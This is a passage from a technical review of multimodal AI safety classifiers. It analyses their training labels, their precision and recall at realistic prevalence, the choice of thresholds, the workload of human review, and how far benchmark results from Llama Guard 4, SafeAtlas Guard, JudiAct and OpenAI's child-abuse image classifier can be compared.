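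A separate study tested the levels by having three people each compare 500 pairs of examples and decide which was riskier, or whether the risk was equal. When both examples had the same level, people called the risk equal in 67.6% of pairs. When the levels were adjacent, they chose the example with the higher level in 61.8% of pairs, called the two equal in 22.4% and chose the one with the lower level in 15.8%. That last figure fell to 5.8% when the levels were at least two steps apart. Only one person judged each pair, so faulty labels can't be distinguished from ordinary differences of opinion.

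In another test, five people assigned levels to 600 examples directly. The original labels matched their most common answer in 52.5% of cases and were within one level of it in 83.8%. The order of the levels is fairly reliable on average, but individual labels are often unreliable.

Even so, the disputed examples seem to help. Guards trained only on the two extreme levels averaged an F1 of about 68% over 11 tests, compared with about 78% for guards trained on all five. Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to the graded labels. However, the two-level guards also had fewer training examples and none of the disputed ones, so some or all of the gain could come from the additional difficult cases.

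### What a guard inherits from other guards

Random labelling errors do little damage. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) tested a text guard trained on deliberately corrupted labels. Its F1 fell by only 0.81 points for every 10% of labels corrupted, and was still 80.6% with 30% corrupted. Random errors don't consistently favour one label, so they partly cancel out over many examples. This may explain why the largest SafeAtlas Guard matched the human answer in 59.8% of cases, compared with 52.5% for the original labels.

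Systematic labelling errors do not cancel out. If a judge regularly misses a certain kind of harm, the new guard repeatedly trains on the same wrong label and learns it. Combining three judges helps only where they make different mistakes.

The judges for SafeAtlas-VL were themselves trained partly on earlier datasets. Llama Guard 4's training data included data from Llama Guard 3 Vision, which Chi and colleagues had labelled by people and by the language model Llama 3.1 405B. A consistent error in that model's labels could therefore pass through Llama Guard 4 into SafeAtlas Guard. *GuardReasoner-VL* (2025) describes training on several public datasets, including half of SPA-VL's training set, with explanations written by GPT-4o.

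Wang and colleagues also based their list of harms on SPA-VL, used its validation data to set their five levels, and tested their guard on its test data. They did not train on SPA-VL's training set, but their guard could still learn its conventions through the judge and the levels. Good results on that test are therefore weaker evidence that the guard works on unfamiliar data.

A guard also learns the policies of the judges that label its training data. Llama Guard 4 can flag ordinary medical advice because Meta's policy covers specialised advice, while a judge with a different policy may correctly allow it. In SafeAtlas-VL, this kind of policy disagreement looks the same as real doubt about the content. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes the same problem in public datasets. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label lets operators treat borderline content as either safe or unsafe,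 and scores improved substantially on two test sets with more permissive labels.

Even the best available judge model may label training data poorly. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) describes building small text guards from data without labels in the required categories. Llama Guard 3 8B had the highest macro-F1 (the average of the per-category F1 scores) of the candidate judges, at only 0.517. Its answers still became the training target, so a small guard that copied it perfectly would also copy its mistakes. The original labels were used only to measure agreement.

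*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that human annotators tend to mark borderline cases as harmful, so a guard that reasonably allows these cases appears to miss violations.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, had five language models label responses about drugs and weapons in BeaverTails, a text dataset. Every pair of models disagreed on 10–20% of the responses. They also studied 350 conversations that 123 people had each rated. Some raters had marked a safe answer as unsafe because the user's message was harmful, although their task was to judge only the answer. Others disagreed because the policy was unclear, for example about whether changing the subject is an acceptable reply to a harmful message. Ratings also differed between demographic groups, which may reflect different values.

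Each cause of disagreement among raters needs a different remedy: better instructions, a clearer policy, or a decision about whose views should count. A majority vote hides the disagreement. The five levels of SafeAtlas-VL preserve it but do not record its cause.

### How much text and how many images

Meta trained Llama Guard 4 on roughly three text-only examples for every example with one or more images. Most of the examples came from the training data of two earlier guards, one for text and one for single images. The image guard's data contained 22,500 labelled requests and 40,034 labelled responses. Meta added multilingual text and examples with several images.

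In *ProGuard*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that such mixtures make guards good at recognising harmful text but poor at recognising harmful images. On their own test set, Llama Guard 4 named the correct harm category for 23.2% of unsafe texts, 7.4% of unsafe combinations of text and image, and 4.9% of unsafe images. This pattern fits their explanation, but Meta did not design Llama Guard 4 to judge images alone, which could also explain the low score on images.

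To avoid this bias, Yu and colleagues trained ProGuard on about 87,000 examples in nearly equal parts: 29,070 texts, 30,000 combinations of text and image, and 27,954 images. The examples came from ten existing datasets and were already labelled safe or unsafe. Three open models then assigned the harm categories, and the team kept a category if at least two models assigned it, which happened in about 93% of cases. In a sample of 300 examples, people agreed with more than 90% of the resulting labels.

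Training data can be biased even when it contains equal numbers of safe and unsafe examples. All the requests in BeaverTails-V, the main source of text-image examples, were unsafe, so Yu and colleagues took the safe ones from a general collection of images and text. A guard could therefore learn to tell the two sources apart instead of recognising harm. Shieldstral's ordinary pictures create the same risk.

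To test the effect of balancing text, image and text-image examples, they trained guards on four sets of 60,000 examples. One set was balanced, and each of the others had only 10,000 examples of one type and 25,000 of each of the other two. When images were scarce, the guard failed almost completely at judging the safety of images. When text was scarce, the guard became worse at sorting harmful text into categories. A shortage of text-image examples had a milder effect. The guard trained on the balanced set was best or nearly best on every task.

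The small number of images does not easily explain the failure on them by itself, since 10,000 is about twice the size of the dataset that Helff and colleagues built for LlavaGuard. A guard can also do well when images are a small share of its training data. Only about 8% of Shieldstral's samples contain an image, yet it had the highest average F1 (83.8%) in Mistral's comparison on image benchmarks. However, Shieldstral had 4.5 million such samples, and ProGuard was trained only with reinforcement learning, which may be more sensitive to imbalance. Equal shares therefore seem sensible for a small dataset but not necessary in general.

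A lack of text-only examples seems to matter less. SafeAtlas Guard was trained without any, yet its largest version averaged an F1 of 83.7% on four text benchmarks, slightly above the best text-only guard in the comparison. The underlying language model had already learned a great deal from text, and the requests and responses in SafeAtlas-VL add more.

The balance between text and images in the training data and the total number of images do not show whether a guard has learned to read several images together. Shieldstral, ProGuard and SafeAtlas Guard trained on inputs with at most one image. Most of the multi-image examples Meta added for Llama Guard 4 contain two to five images, but Meta does not state how many examples there are or who labelled them. It also does not say whether the harm was usually visible in a single image or, as in the research dataset MIIT, only when the images were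 read together. If one image was usually harmful by itself, the guard could do well in training by checking each image separately.

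## The trade-off between missed harm and false alarms

Meta tested Llama Guard 4 on text, single images and several images at once, using its own test sets. The model classified an assistant's responses. The image and English figures are averages over 13 hazard categories.

| Input | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| English text | 69% | 11% | 61% |
| Text in seven other languages | 43% | 3% | 51% |
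| One image | 41% | 9% | 38% |
| Several images | 61% | 9% | 52% |

On average, the guard missed 59% of unsafe responses when the request contained one image and 39% when it contained several. It wrongly flagged 9% of safe responses in both cases.

### Why the figures do not show that several images are easier

The recall figures for single-image and multi-image inputs come from different test sets, so a difference in difficulty between the sets could explain the whole gap. Suppose a guard catches 80% of blatant violations and 30% of subtle ones, regardless of the number of images. If 22% of the violations in the single-image test are blatant, its recall is 0.22 × 80% + 0.78 × 30% = 41%. If 62% are blatant in the multi-image test, its recall there is 61%.

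Results for the previous guard, Llama Guard 3 Vision, suggest that measured performance depends heavily on the test. In 2024 Meta reported that the guard had a recall of 91.6% and a false positive rate of 1.6% on responses. The comparison published with Llama Guard 4 implies that the same guard had a recall of only about 31% and a false positive rate of 9% on the newer single-image test. Averaging over categories does not explain the drop, since the guard's average F1 score across 13 categories was about 88% on the old test and about 30% on the new one. The newer test must have contained much harder cases or labelled them differently. Recall differed by about 60 points between the two tests, three times the gap between single-image and multi-image inputs.

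The averages can also be unstable because each category counts equally, even if the test contains few examples of it. In a category with ten unsafe responses, a single extra miss lowers the category's recall by ten points and the overall average by almost one point.

The scores may also depend less on the images than they appear to, because the guard judged responses. A response often states the harmful content in words, and Llama Guard 3 Vision relied mainly on those words. To isolate the effect of the number of images, a test would have to present the same harmful content in one image and then across several. Meta also warns that performance may differ with many more images, because its tests mostly used a few, most often three.

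### What the error rates mean in ordinary traffic

An operator also needs to know what share of the flagged cases are unsafe. Suppose 1% of 10,000 multi-image exchanges are unsafe and Llama Guard 4's average error rates apply. The guard would catch 61 of the 100 unsafe exchanges. It would also flag 9% of the 9,900 safe ones, which is 891 false alarms. Its precision would therefore be 61 / (61 + 891) = 6.4%.

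The same calculation for other levels of prevalence gives:

| Prevalence | Unsafe | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Precision |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.1% | 10 | 6 | 4 | 899 | 0.7% |
| 1% | 100 | 61 | 39 | 891 | 6.4% |
| 10% | 1,000 | 610 | 390 | 810 | 43.0% |
| 50% | 5,000 | 3,050 | 1,950 | 450 | 87.1% |

The number of false alarms changes little between the first three rows because most of the traffic is safe in all of them. What changes is the number of unsafe cases available to catch. With recall *r*, false positive rate *f* and prevalence *p*, the ratio of correct flags to false alarms is:

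correct flags / false alarms = (r / f) × p / (1 − p)

The ratio of recall to false positive rate, r / f, depends on the guard, while the ratio of unsafe to safe exchanges depends on the traffic. For Llama Guard 4 with several images, r / f is 0.61 / 0.09, or about 6.8. At 1% prevalence there is one unsafe exchange for every 99 safe ones, so there are about 6.8 correct flags for every 99 false alarms. For half of all flags to be correct, r / f would have to be 99. At a recall of 61%, that requires a false positive rate of about 0.6%, roughly a fifteenth of the actual 9%.

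For English text, r / f is slightly lower, at 6.3, which would give a precision of 6.0% at 1% prevalence. The higher F1 for English text in the first table doesn't mean that flags on English text would be more reliable at that prevalence, because the guard flags more of the safe text as well as more of the unsafe text.

An operator who looks only at the traffic the guard lets through could easily overestimate how much protection it provides. In the example with 1% prevalence, the guard passes 9,048 exchanges, of which 99.6% are safe, but 99% of all exchanges were already safe before filtering.

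### Moving the threshold

The recall an operator loses by raising the threshold depends on how much the scores of safe and unsafe inputs overlap. The table shows this for a hypothetical guard whose scores for the two groups follow bell curves of equal width, spaced so that one threshold gives the 61% recall and 9% false positive rate used above. It compares that threshold with a higher one and two lower ones. The counts are for 10,000 inputs, 1% of them unsafe. In a balanced test, half the inputs are unsafe.

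| Recall | False positive rate | Caught | False alarms | F1, balanced test | F1, 1% unsafe |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 24% | 1% | 24 | 99 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 61% | 9% | 61 | 891 | 0.72 | 0.12 |
| 78% | 20% | 78 | 1,980 | 0.79 | 0.07 |
| 86% | 30% | 86 | 2,970 | 0.80 | 0.05 |

As the classifier catches more unsafe inputs, each additional catch brings more false alarms. Moving from the first row to the second adds about 21 false alarms for each additional unsafe input caught, the next step adds about 64, and the last adds about 124.

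F1 on the balanced test is highest in the last row, where the guard flags almost a third of all safe inputs. At 1% prevalence the order reverses, and that row has the lowest F1. A developer who picks the threshold with the best F1 on a balanced benchmark can therefore get a guard that raises too many false alarms when harmful inputs are rare.

The formula for F1 on a balanced test shows why:

F1 = 2r / (1 + r + f)

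On the balanced benchmark, at the second row's values, a one-point increase in recall raises F1 by as much as a 1.8-point increase in the false positive rate lowers it. In traffic with 1% prevalence, the same two changes would mean one more harmful input caught and about 177 more false alarms per 10,000 inputs.

The 2024 test of Llama Guard 3 Vision is a real example of this effect. Meta compared the guard with GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, on requests with images. GPT-4o flagged 48.5% of the safe requests and the guard flagged 5.2%, yet GPT-4o's F1 score was only seven points lower, at 66.1% against 73.3%. About 41% of the requests were unsafe. If only 1% had been, the same error rates would have given F1 scores of about 3% for GPT-4o and 18% for the guard.

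Developers can avoid the problem by reporting recall at a fixed, low false positive rate. Na, for example, reported GuardReasoner-VL's recall with false alarms limited to 1% of safe cases. An operator can then see how much harmful content the classifier catches at a tolerable false alarm rate.

### Errors that a threshold cannot fix

Llama Guard 3 Vision did much better on responses than on requests in the same 2024 test, with recall of 91.6% versus 62.3% and a false positive rate of 1.6% versus 5.2%. If 1% of 10,000 cases were harmful, these rates would give about 92 correct flags and 158 false alarms for responses, and about 62 correct flags and 515 false alarms for requests. The guard's poor recall on the newer test makes the absolute numbers doubtful today, but the contrast between responses and requests is still informative.

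Meta attributes the contrast to ambiguous requests. If a user sends a photo of a lamp and a pistol and asks "how do I buy this", the guard gives the same score whichever object the user means, so any threshold will either block the question about the lamp or allow the one about the pistol.

Missing facts cause a similar problem. Meta's policy forbids defamation, intellectual property violations and false information about voting procedures. A guard may lack the current facts needed to judge this content, such as the date of an election. Meta recommends more complex systems for services where these categories are especially important.

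The overall figures also don't show the large differences between categories. When classifying responses, Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of 99.5% for indiscriminate weapons and 76.4% for specialised advice. Its lowest score was 69.8% for child sexual exploitation, where misses are particularly serious.

### A deployed classifier for child sexual abuse imagery

OpenAI (2026) released a classifier for child sexual abuse images in November, along with a model card, a document that describes a model's purpose, tests and limitations. The classifier judges images alone. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) explains that platforms have long used hash matching, which compares uploads with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. Hash matching cannot recognise newly made images, including AI-generated ones, so platforms need a classifier to estimate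 how likely those images are to show abuse. ROOST makes free safety software and connected its review tool, Coop, to the classifier at launch, so it is not an independent observer.

OpenAI estimates that, on images uploaded by users, its new classifier would flag 48% fewer images than its existing tool while finding roughly the same number of abusive ones (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings*, 2026). Precision would therefore rise by a factor of about 1 / 0.52, or 1.9, which agrees with OpenAI's statement that a flagged image was about twice as likely to contain abuse.

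This lets reviewers find as much abuse by looking at about half as many images. But the new tool's precision still depends on the old tool's. If 50 of every 1,000 images flagged by the old tool were abusive, precision would rise from 5% to about 10%. If 300 were abusive, it would rise from 30% to about 58%. The estimate also does not measure how many abusive images both tools missed.

Three companies that tried the classifier early reported results of their own, but each measured something different:

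- At fal, which hosts image and video generators, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material. This is a precision figure for the highest scores only.
- At invideo AI, a video-generation company, one in four flagged cases led to a ban. Precision could be higher, since a company may not ban every user whose content it confirms as abusive.
- SafetyKit, a moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children. This is recall on one kind of material, without a false positive rate.

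#### Where precision and recall may be lower

According to ROOST's account of the model card, precision on a held-out test set can differ greatly from precision in real traffic. Differences in how common harmful images are can be enough to cause this gap, for example between a platform for family photographs and one with a known abuse problem. The classifier also performs worse on images of the youngest children, and OpenAI has not tested it on video.

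Recall differs sharply between racial groups of children. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the classifier's main signal flagged about 61.3% of the abusive images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5–90.3% for the other racial groups. It therefore missed about 39% in the first group and 10–16% in the others. If the test set resembles real material, the classifier is much more likely to miss abuse of Black children.

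An operator cannot easily correct this by adjusting the threshold. Lowering it for every image would catch more abuse of Black children but would also produce more false alarms across the whole platform. Setting a separate threshold for each group would require software that guesses a child's race, and its errors would add to the classifier's. Rodriguez and colleagues want OpenAI to investigate the cause and show an improvement. They also note that the company depends on third-party datasets and that American racial categories do not measure physical appearance.

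They still welcome the publication, because other developers of such classifiers have not released model cards and outsiders cannot tell whether their tools are better or worse. One co-author, Camille François, is ROOST's founding president, so this praise comes partly from a launch partner. The disparity comes from OpenAI's own test, and the company had little reason to exaggerate it.

An earlier article, *Why AI ‘Model Cards’ Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety* (François, Mitchell and colleagues, 2026), describes two ways to detect new abuse images. Some developers train a classifier on confirmed abuse material. Others combine a nudity detector with software that estimates age, which avoids training on images that are in most cases illegal to possess. The combined method can miss images in which the child's face is hidden or the nudity is not explicit. If the age estimator needs a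 face, lowering the threshold does not help it detect images without a visible one. Buyers often do not know which method a product uses, so they cannot predict which images it will miss.

### Human review and the cost of each error

The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Suppose that a guard gives an input a probability *P* of being unsafe and that this probability is accurate. Passing the input has an expected cost of *P* times the cost of a miss, and flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *P*) times the cost of a false alarm. If a miss costs *k* times as much as a false alarm, flagging is the better choice when:

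P > 1 / (1 + k)

If a missed harm and a false alarm are equally bad, the operator should flag inputs with more than a 50% probability of being harmful. If a missed harm is 99 times as bad, the operator should flag everything above 1%.

Human review makes false alarms less harmful, because a flagged harmless image takes up a reviewer's time instead of leading directly to a blocked message or a closed account. This allows a lower threshold, but the workload can become very large. At Llama Guard 4's rates for several images, a service with one million exchanges a day, 1% of them unsafe, would receive 95,200 flags a day. At one minute per flag, reviewing them would take almost 1,600 hours, or about 200 people working eight-hour shifts. At the invented guard's strictest threshold, about 26 people would be enough, but the guard would miss 76% of the unsafe exchanges. Checking each image in a post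 separately also creates more chances for a false alarm.

Operators can reduce reviewers' workload by using more than one threshold. They can automatically block the highest-scoring inputs, send the middle range to reviewers and pass the rest. Even without automatic blocking, scores can determine the order of review. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* cites Google's Content Safety API, which assigns images and videos a review priority that rises with the likelihood of abuse.

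The case for a low threshold is strong for child sexual abuse images. François and colleagues note that previously unseen material is the most likely to show a child who is still being harmed. ROOST explains that organisations that want free access to OpenAI's classifier must have human reviewers and be able to report abuse to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which receives such reports in the United States. But false alarms delay the review of real cases.

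A false alarm does more harm to the user when no reviewer checks it. Newsroom America also describes new warnings in ChatGPT for users who appear to be looking for abusive material. OpenAI removes the flagged conversation and suspends the user's access for 24 hours, and repeated violations can lead to account closure or a report to the authorities. A threshold suitable for putting an image in a review queue may be much too low for these penalties.

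With self-harm, missed harm and false alarms can hurt the same people. François and colleagues warn that overly aggressive detection can put vulnerable young people under surveillance when they seek support, while weak detection misses real crises. A classifier also has to distinguish posts that discuss self-harm from posts that promote it. François and colleagues argue that teams without published error rates set thresholds incorrectly, assign reviewers to the wrong cases and sometimes give up on useful tools. Even good figures need a safety margin, because deliberately manipulated inputs can raise error rates above those in ordinary tests.

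### Warning or asking instead of blocking

Some tests measure what reaches the user instead of the guard's verdict. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports how often prompts designed to produce forbidden images succeeded despite all safeguards. Unsafe images appeared for 1.09% of prompts with one new model and 1.41% with another, compared with 1.64% for ChatGPT Images 2.0. OpenAI found neither improvement statistically significant. Every prompt was adversarial, so a system that refused all requests would have scored 0%. The test therefore doesn't measure how often the safeguards block ordinary users' harmless requests.

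He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Guarding with Judgment*, measured both safety and useful help, and also gave their guard more than two options. In their example, a user asks where the lift is and attaches a picture that shows flames and smoke. Giving directions to the lift would be dangerous, but a refusal would leave the user without help in a fire. Their guard, JudiAct, chooses between four actions:

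- allow, which permits ordinary help;
- warn, which permits help with a necessary warning or restriction;
- review, which asks for clarification or verification;
- refuse, which blocks help that the rules forbid.

For the lift question, the right action is to give a warning and directions for a safe evacuation. If the user asks whether to use a fire extinguisher with an illegible label, the right action is to check its type first. The review option also suits the photograph of the lamp and the pistol, since the assistant could ask which object the user wants to buy.

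JudiAct first writes three short notes on what the image and text establish, what condition the help depends on, and how the rules apply. It then checks the notes against the original input and chooses the most probable action. He et al. built it from a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL and trained it on 20,126 labelled requests and answers. Across the whole dataset, the first two people to label a case chose the same action 85.5% of the time. Only 82 of their 4,032 disagreements were between allow and refuse, and the rest involved at least one of the two middle options.

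To measure the effect on users, He and colleagues placed several guards in front of the same assistant. When a guard with only two verdicts labelled a request unsafe, the system refused it. The safety column in the table averages scores on five benchmarks of harmful requests. The other column averages scores on four benchmarks that test helpfulness and risks that depend on context. Higher scores are better in both columns.

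| Guard that checks requests | Safety | Help and context |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 76.5% | 67.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 80.8% | 68.7% |
| Shieldstral | 85.5% | 65.6% |
| GuardReasoner-VL Eco | 85.1% | 68.0% |
| GuardReasoner-Omni | 92.7% | 47.8% |
| JudiAct | 86.2% | 69.8% |

When checking requests, GuardReasoner-Omni had the highest safety score but reduced the score for help and context by almost 20 points. When it checked the assistant's answers instead, its safety score was slightly lower, at 90.1%, but the score for help and context was much higher, at 61.5%. Llama Guard 4 performed about the same in both positions, scoring 80.1% for safety and 68.1% for help and context when it checked answers.

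Among the guards in the table, JudiAct had the best score for help and context and the second-best for safety, but its lead over GuardReasoner-VL Eco was small: 1.8 points for help and context and 1.1 for safety. On SIUO, a benchmark of images and requests that are harmless alone but risky together, JudiAct scored 43.7%, compared with 47.3% without any guard. It is also slow for a check that runs before every answer, taking a median of about 4.5 seconds per case.

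JudiAct beat Shieldstral on both measures in the table, but probably not through better detection alone. When He and colleagues reduced JudiAct's four actions to two verdicts and tested it on three public benchmarks, its average F1 was 74.6%, slightly below Shieldstral's 76.1%. This suggests that the additional actions helped, but the evidence is indirect because the two comparisons use different benchmarks and the guards differ in their training data and underlying models.

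The review action is the least reliable of the four. On He and colleagues' test set, JudiAct's F1 for this action was 61.3% on requests and 46.3% on answers, compared with more than 80% for refusals. In the test with the assistant, the review action produced only a fixed request for clarification. The users never replied, so it is unknown how often a clarifying question would have led to safe and useful help.

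## How well guards transfer to new images, policies and kinds of input

Meta measured Llama Guard 4's error rates on its own test sets. Other developers have since run the guard on pictures without text, and its F1 ranged from 18.3% to 84.9% across tests. Part of this range reflects how well the guard recognises harm in different kinds of picture. The rest comes from how the testers ran it and which policies their labels follow. A single benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how a guard will perform on an operator's own images.

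### Conversation guards and images alone

The table gives F1 scores, in percent, from a comparison that Wang and colleagues published in August 2026. Two of the tests, HarmImageTest and the LlavaGuard test set, contain only images. The developers of GuardReasoner-VL assembled the first from public datasets, and Helff and colleagues made the second. The second-to-last column averages three tests of requests, and the last column averages two tests of responses. A suffix such as 8B gives a guard's size in billions of parameters.

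| Guard | HarmImageTest | LlavaGuard test | Requests with an image | Responses with an image |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision-11B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 42.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama Guard 4-12B | 26.4 | 18.3 | 55.7 | 51.9 |
| Nemotron 3.5-4B | 49.5 | 43.0 | 82.8 | 73.9 |
| LlavaGuard-7B | 65.7 | 75.6 | 53.6 | 46.4 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 86.8 | 69.0 |
| ProGuard-7B | 69.6 | 70.2 | 78.3 | 72.1 |
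| SafeAtlas Guard-8B | 68.4 | 71.7 | 87.6 | 77.7 |

Llama Guard 3 Vision flagged none of the unsafe images in either image-only test. Llama Guard 4's score on images alone was less than half its score on requests. Nemotron 3.5, the guard from Singh and colleagues, did far better on requests, but its F1 also fell by 33 to 40 points on images alone. *Shieldstral* reports the same weakness in Llama Guard 4 and Nemotron 3.5 and attributes it to their focus on conversations.

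LlavaGuard, which Helff and colleagues trained on images alone, shows the opposite pattern. It had the highest score on its own test set but was weak on requests and responses. The last three guards in the table were trained on both conversations and standalone images, and none scores very poorly on either. The type of training data seems to matter more than the guard's size, since GuardReasoner-VL-3B beat the much larger Llama Guard 4 in every column.

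### How a test can produce a zero

A guard may score zero because of how its policy is worded, even if it can recognise what a picture shows. Meta's hazard categories describe responses, and most of the crime categories cover responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" the crime. A photograph of a rifle does none of these things by itself, so "safe" may be the correct verdict under Meta's policy. The sexual content category covers responses that "contain erotica", which fits a picture much more easily.

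*SingGuard*, from June 2026, reports results that largely follow this pattern. On images alone, Llama Guard 3 Vision had an F1 of 83% for nudity, 19% for violence and 0.25% for weapons. A guard with no false alarms would score 0.25% if it caught about one weapon picture in 800. Llama Guard 3 Vision scored 72% on crime scenes, which the wording of the categories does not explain. That score is hard to interpret, because a guard that flagged every picture would also get 72% if 56% of the test pictures were unsafe.

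The input format probably matters as well. Meta built these guards to classify a turn in a conversation, so a tester with only a picture has to decide what text, if any, goes around it. On the LlavaGuard test, Wang and colleagues measured an F1 of 18.3% for Llama Guard 4, while Yu and colleagues measured 55.0%. The two teams agreed much more closely on other results:

| Guard and test | Wang and colleagues | Yu and colleagues |
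|---|---:|---:|
| Llama Guard 4, LlavaGuard images | 18.3% | 55.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 Vision, LlavaGuard images | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B, LlavaGuard images | 67.1% | 70.4% |
| ProGuard-7B, LlavaGuard images | 70.2% | 74.3% |
| Llama Guard 4, BeaverTails-V requests | 42.5% | 44.5% |

Llama Guard 4 therefore appears to be unusually sensitive to how a tester presents a picture without text. Scoring rules can add to such gaps. *SingGuard* counts any output without a recognisable verdict as an error, so an unsafe image that gets such an output counts as missed. An operator who wants to check images with a conversation guard should test it with the exact input format that the product will use.

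### Two high averages that cannot be compared

SafeAtlas Guard-8B averaged an F1 of 79.7% on seven multimodal tasks, and Shieldstral averaged 83.8% on three image benchmarks. Each was the best result in its developers' own comparison. The two averages cover different tests, so the four-point difference does not show that Shieldstral is better. Two of SafeAtlas Guard's tasks require judging responses, on which most guards score lower than on requests, while none of Shieldstral's benchmarks include responses.

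The two averages share only the LlavaGuard test and VLGuard, a set of requests with images. SafeAtlas Guard-8B averages 82.9% on these two tests alone. The LlavaGuard test also differed between the two comparisons, because some of its images were no longer available when Mistral tested Shieldstral. LlavaGuard scored 81.4% on its own test in Mistral's comparison and 75.6% in the one by Wang and colleagues. That difference is larger than the gap between the two averages, although the teams may have used different versions of LlavaGuard.

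He and colleagues ran both guards on the same three tasks, and SafeAtlas Guard-8B was ahead on all of them:

| Task | SafeAtlas Guard-8B | Shieldstral |
|---|---:|---:|
| BeaverTails-V responses | 79.1% | 76.5% |
| SPA-VL requests | 81.1% | 68.1% |
| SPA-VL responses | 75.2% | 66.8% |

This is the most direct comparison available, but it favours SafeAtlas Guard because its developers used validation data from both datasets to define their five safety levels. The comparison also includes no images without text, and Mistral used separate questions to train Shieldstral on those.

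### How solid is the SafeAtlas lead?

Wang and colleagues reported that their own guard, SafeAtlas Guard-8B, scored 4.1 points higher than the next-best guard, GuardReasoner-VL-3B, on the seven multimodal tasks. The comparison favoured their guard because they chose its threshold for each test to give the highest F1 on validation data, while the other guards kept their normal decision rules.

The chosen thresholds range from 20 to 65 on the guard's 0-to-100 scale. The threshold for the LlavaGuard test was 20, so the guard flagged content rated "safe leaning disputed", which scores about 25 and is on the safe side of the guard's own scale. An operator without labelled examples from the new source could not choose a threshold this way.

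An ablation gives a rough idea of how much the continuous score and its tuned thresholds helped. Over all 11 tests, including the text-only ones, the final 8B guard averaged 81.2% and GuardReasoner-VL-3B averaged 76.8%. The version that writes its level as text averaged at most 78.7%. So at least 2.5 points of the final guard's 4.4-point lead came with the continuous score and tuned thresholds, and its lead without them would be about one or two points.

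Reusing validation data is a smaller concern. Four of the seven multimodal tasks come from BeaverTails-V and SPA-VL, the datasets used to define the levels. On the other three, SafeAtlas Guard-8B averages 78.1% and GuardReasoner-VL-3B 73.3%, so its lead is slightly larger there. The scores He and colleagues measured are also within about one point of the developers' own, so an error in the original evaluation is unlikely.

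Results on the developers' own benchmark, SafeAtlas-Bench, deserve much less weight. Llama Guard 4 and two other guards labelled its requests and responses, and SafeAtlas Guard was trained on labels made in the same way. SafeAtlas Guard scored 95.4% on the requests and 93.2% on the responses, well above its results elsewhere. Llama Guard 4 also scored higher on the responses it had helped to label (74.3%) than on the outside tests (51.9%). It did not help to label the benchmark's images, where its F1 was only 25.9%. The average of 79.7% leaves out SafeAtlas-Bench, so the published lead does not depend on it.

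BeaverTails-V, one of the seven tasks, is also a poor test of false alarms. All its requests are unsafe, so a guard that flagged everything would get a perfect score. LLaVAShield, a guard for longer conversations with images, had the highest F1 on these requests, at 98.9%. It also caught 99% of the unsafe images in *SingGuard*'s benchmark, but only 34% of the images it flagged were unsafe.

SafeAtlas Guard-8B trailed another guard on both image-only tests, scoring 1.2 points below ProGuard-7B on HarmImageTest and 3.9 points below LlavaGuard on LlavaGuard's own test. Both competitors had the advantage of familiar material. ProGuard's training data included images from the GuardReasoner-VL collection, and LlavaGuard learned from the training split of its own dataset. SafeAtlas Guard came close without training on either collection, which is more relevant to an operator with unfamiliar images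 than the model's lead in the overall average.

### Different policies or a failure to recognise harm

Meta does not publish a comparison of Llama Guard 4 with other companies' guards. It argues that direct comparisons aren't possible because competitors' models usually follow different safety policies. This is reasonable, since the policy determines what counts as a miss or a false alarm.

But policy differences with outside testers cannot account for all of Llama Guard 4's misses. In Meta's own single-image test, which used Meta's policy, the guard caught only 41% of unsafe responses, although this figure is for responses and not images alone.

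Results from general-purpose models help show where policy matters most. The table gives F1 in percent on four of *SingGuard*'s image-only tests. UnsafeBench is the broad collection by Qu and colleagues.

| Model | UnsafeBench | Nudity | Weapons | Violence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 54.3 | 86.3 | 86.8 | 87.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 49.6 | 80.1 | 87.2 | 89.5 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 48.5 | 84.9 | 66.3 | 67.2 |
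| LlavaGuard | 57.8 | 87.3 | 91.6 | 99.1 |
| GuardReasoner-VL | 84.2 | 86.9 | 90.3 | 85.2 |
| SingGuard-4B | 80.0 | 91.9 | 97.7 | 100.0 |

GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro recognise weapons and violence well, so poor vision is unlikely to explain their low scores on UnsafeBench. More likely, they disagree with the people who labelled the benchmark about which images are unsafe. Llama Guard 4 scores almost the same as Gemini 3 Pro on UnsafeBench, so its score there is weak evidence of what it can recognise. Its lower scores for weapons and violence are stronger evidence of poor recognition, but the wording of Meta's categories could explain those too.

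SingGuard's high scores come partly from training on similar data. It was trained on the training split of UnsafeBench, so its 80.0% on that benchmark does not measure transfer to a new policy.

#### Real and AI-generated images

UnsafeBench contains both real and AI-generated images, which makes it relevant to companies that screen the output of image generators. The scores in *SingGuard* and *Shieldstral* combine the two kinds, so a guard with an F1 of 80% could be equally good at both or much better with real images than with AI-generated ones.

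Training on both real and generated images, as Wang and colleagues did, may reduce such a gap, but they did not test the two kinds separately either. An operator who screens a new image generator therefore needs a labelled sample of its output.

### Changing the policy while the content stays the same

A better way to separate policy from recognition is to give a guard a written policy, record its verdict, and then change the policy but not the content. If the verdict changes when it should, the guard has both recognised what matters in the picture and applied the rule. Several benchmarks for policy-adaptive guards use this idea.

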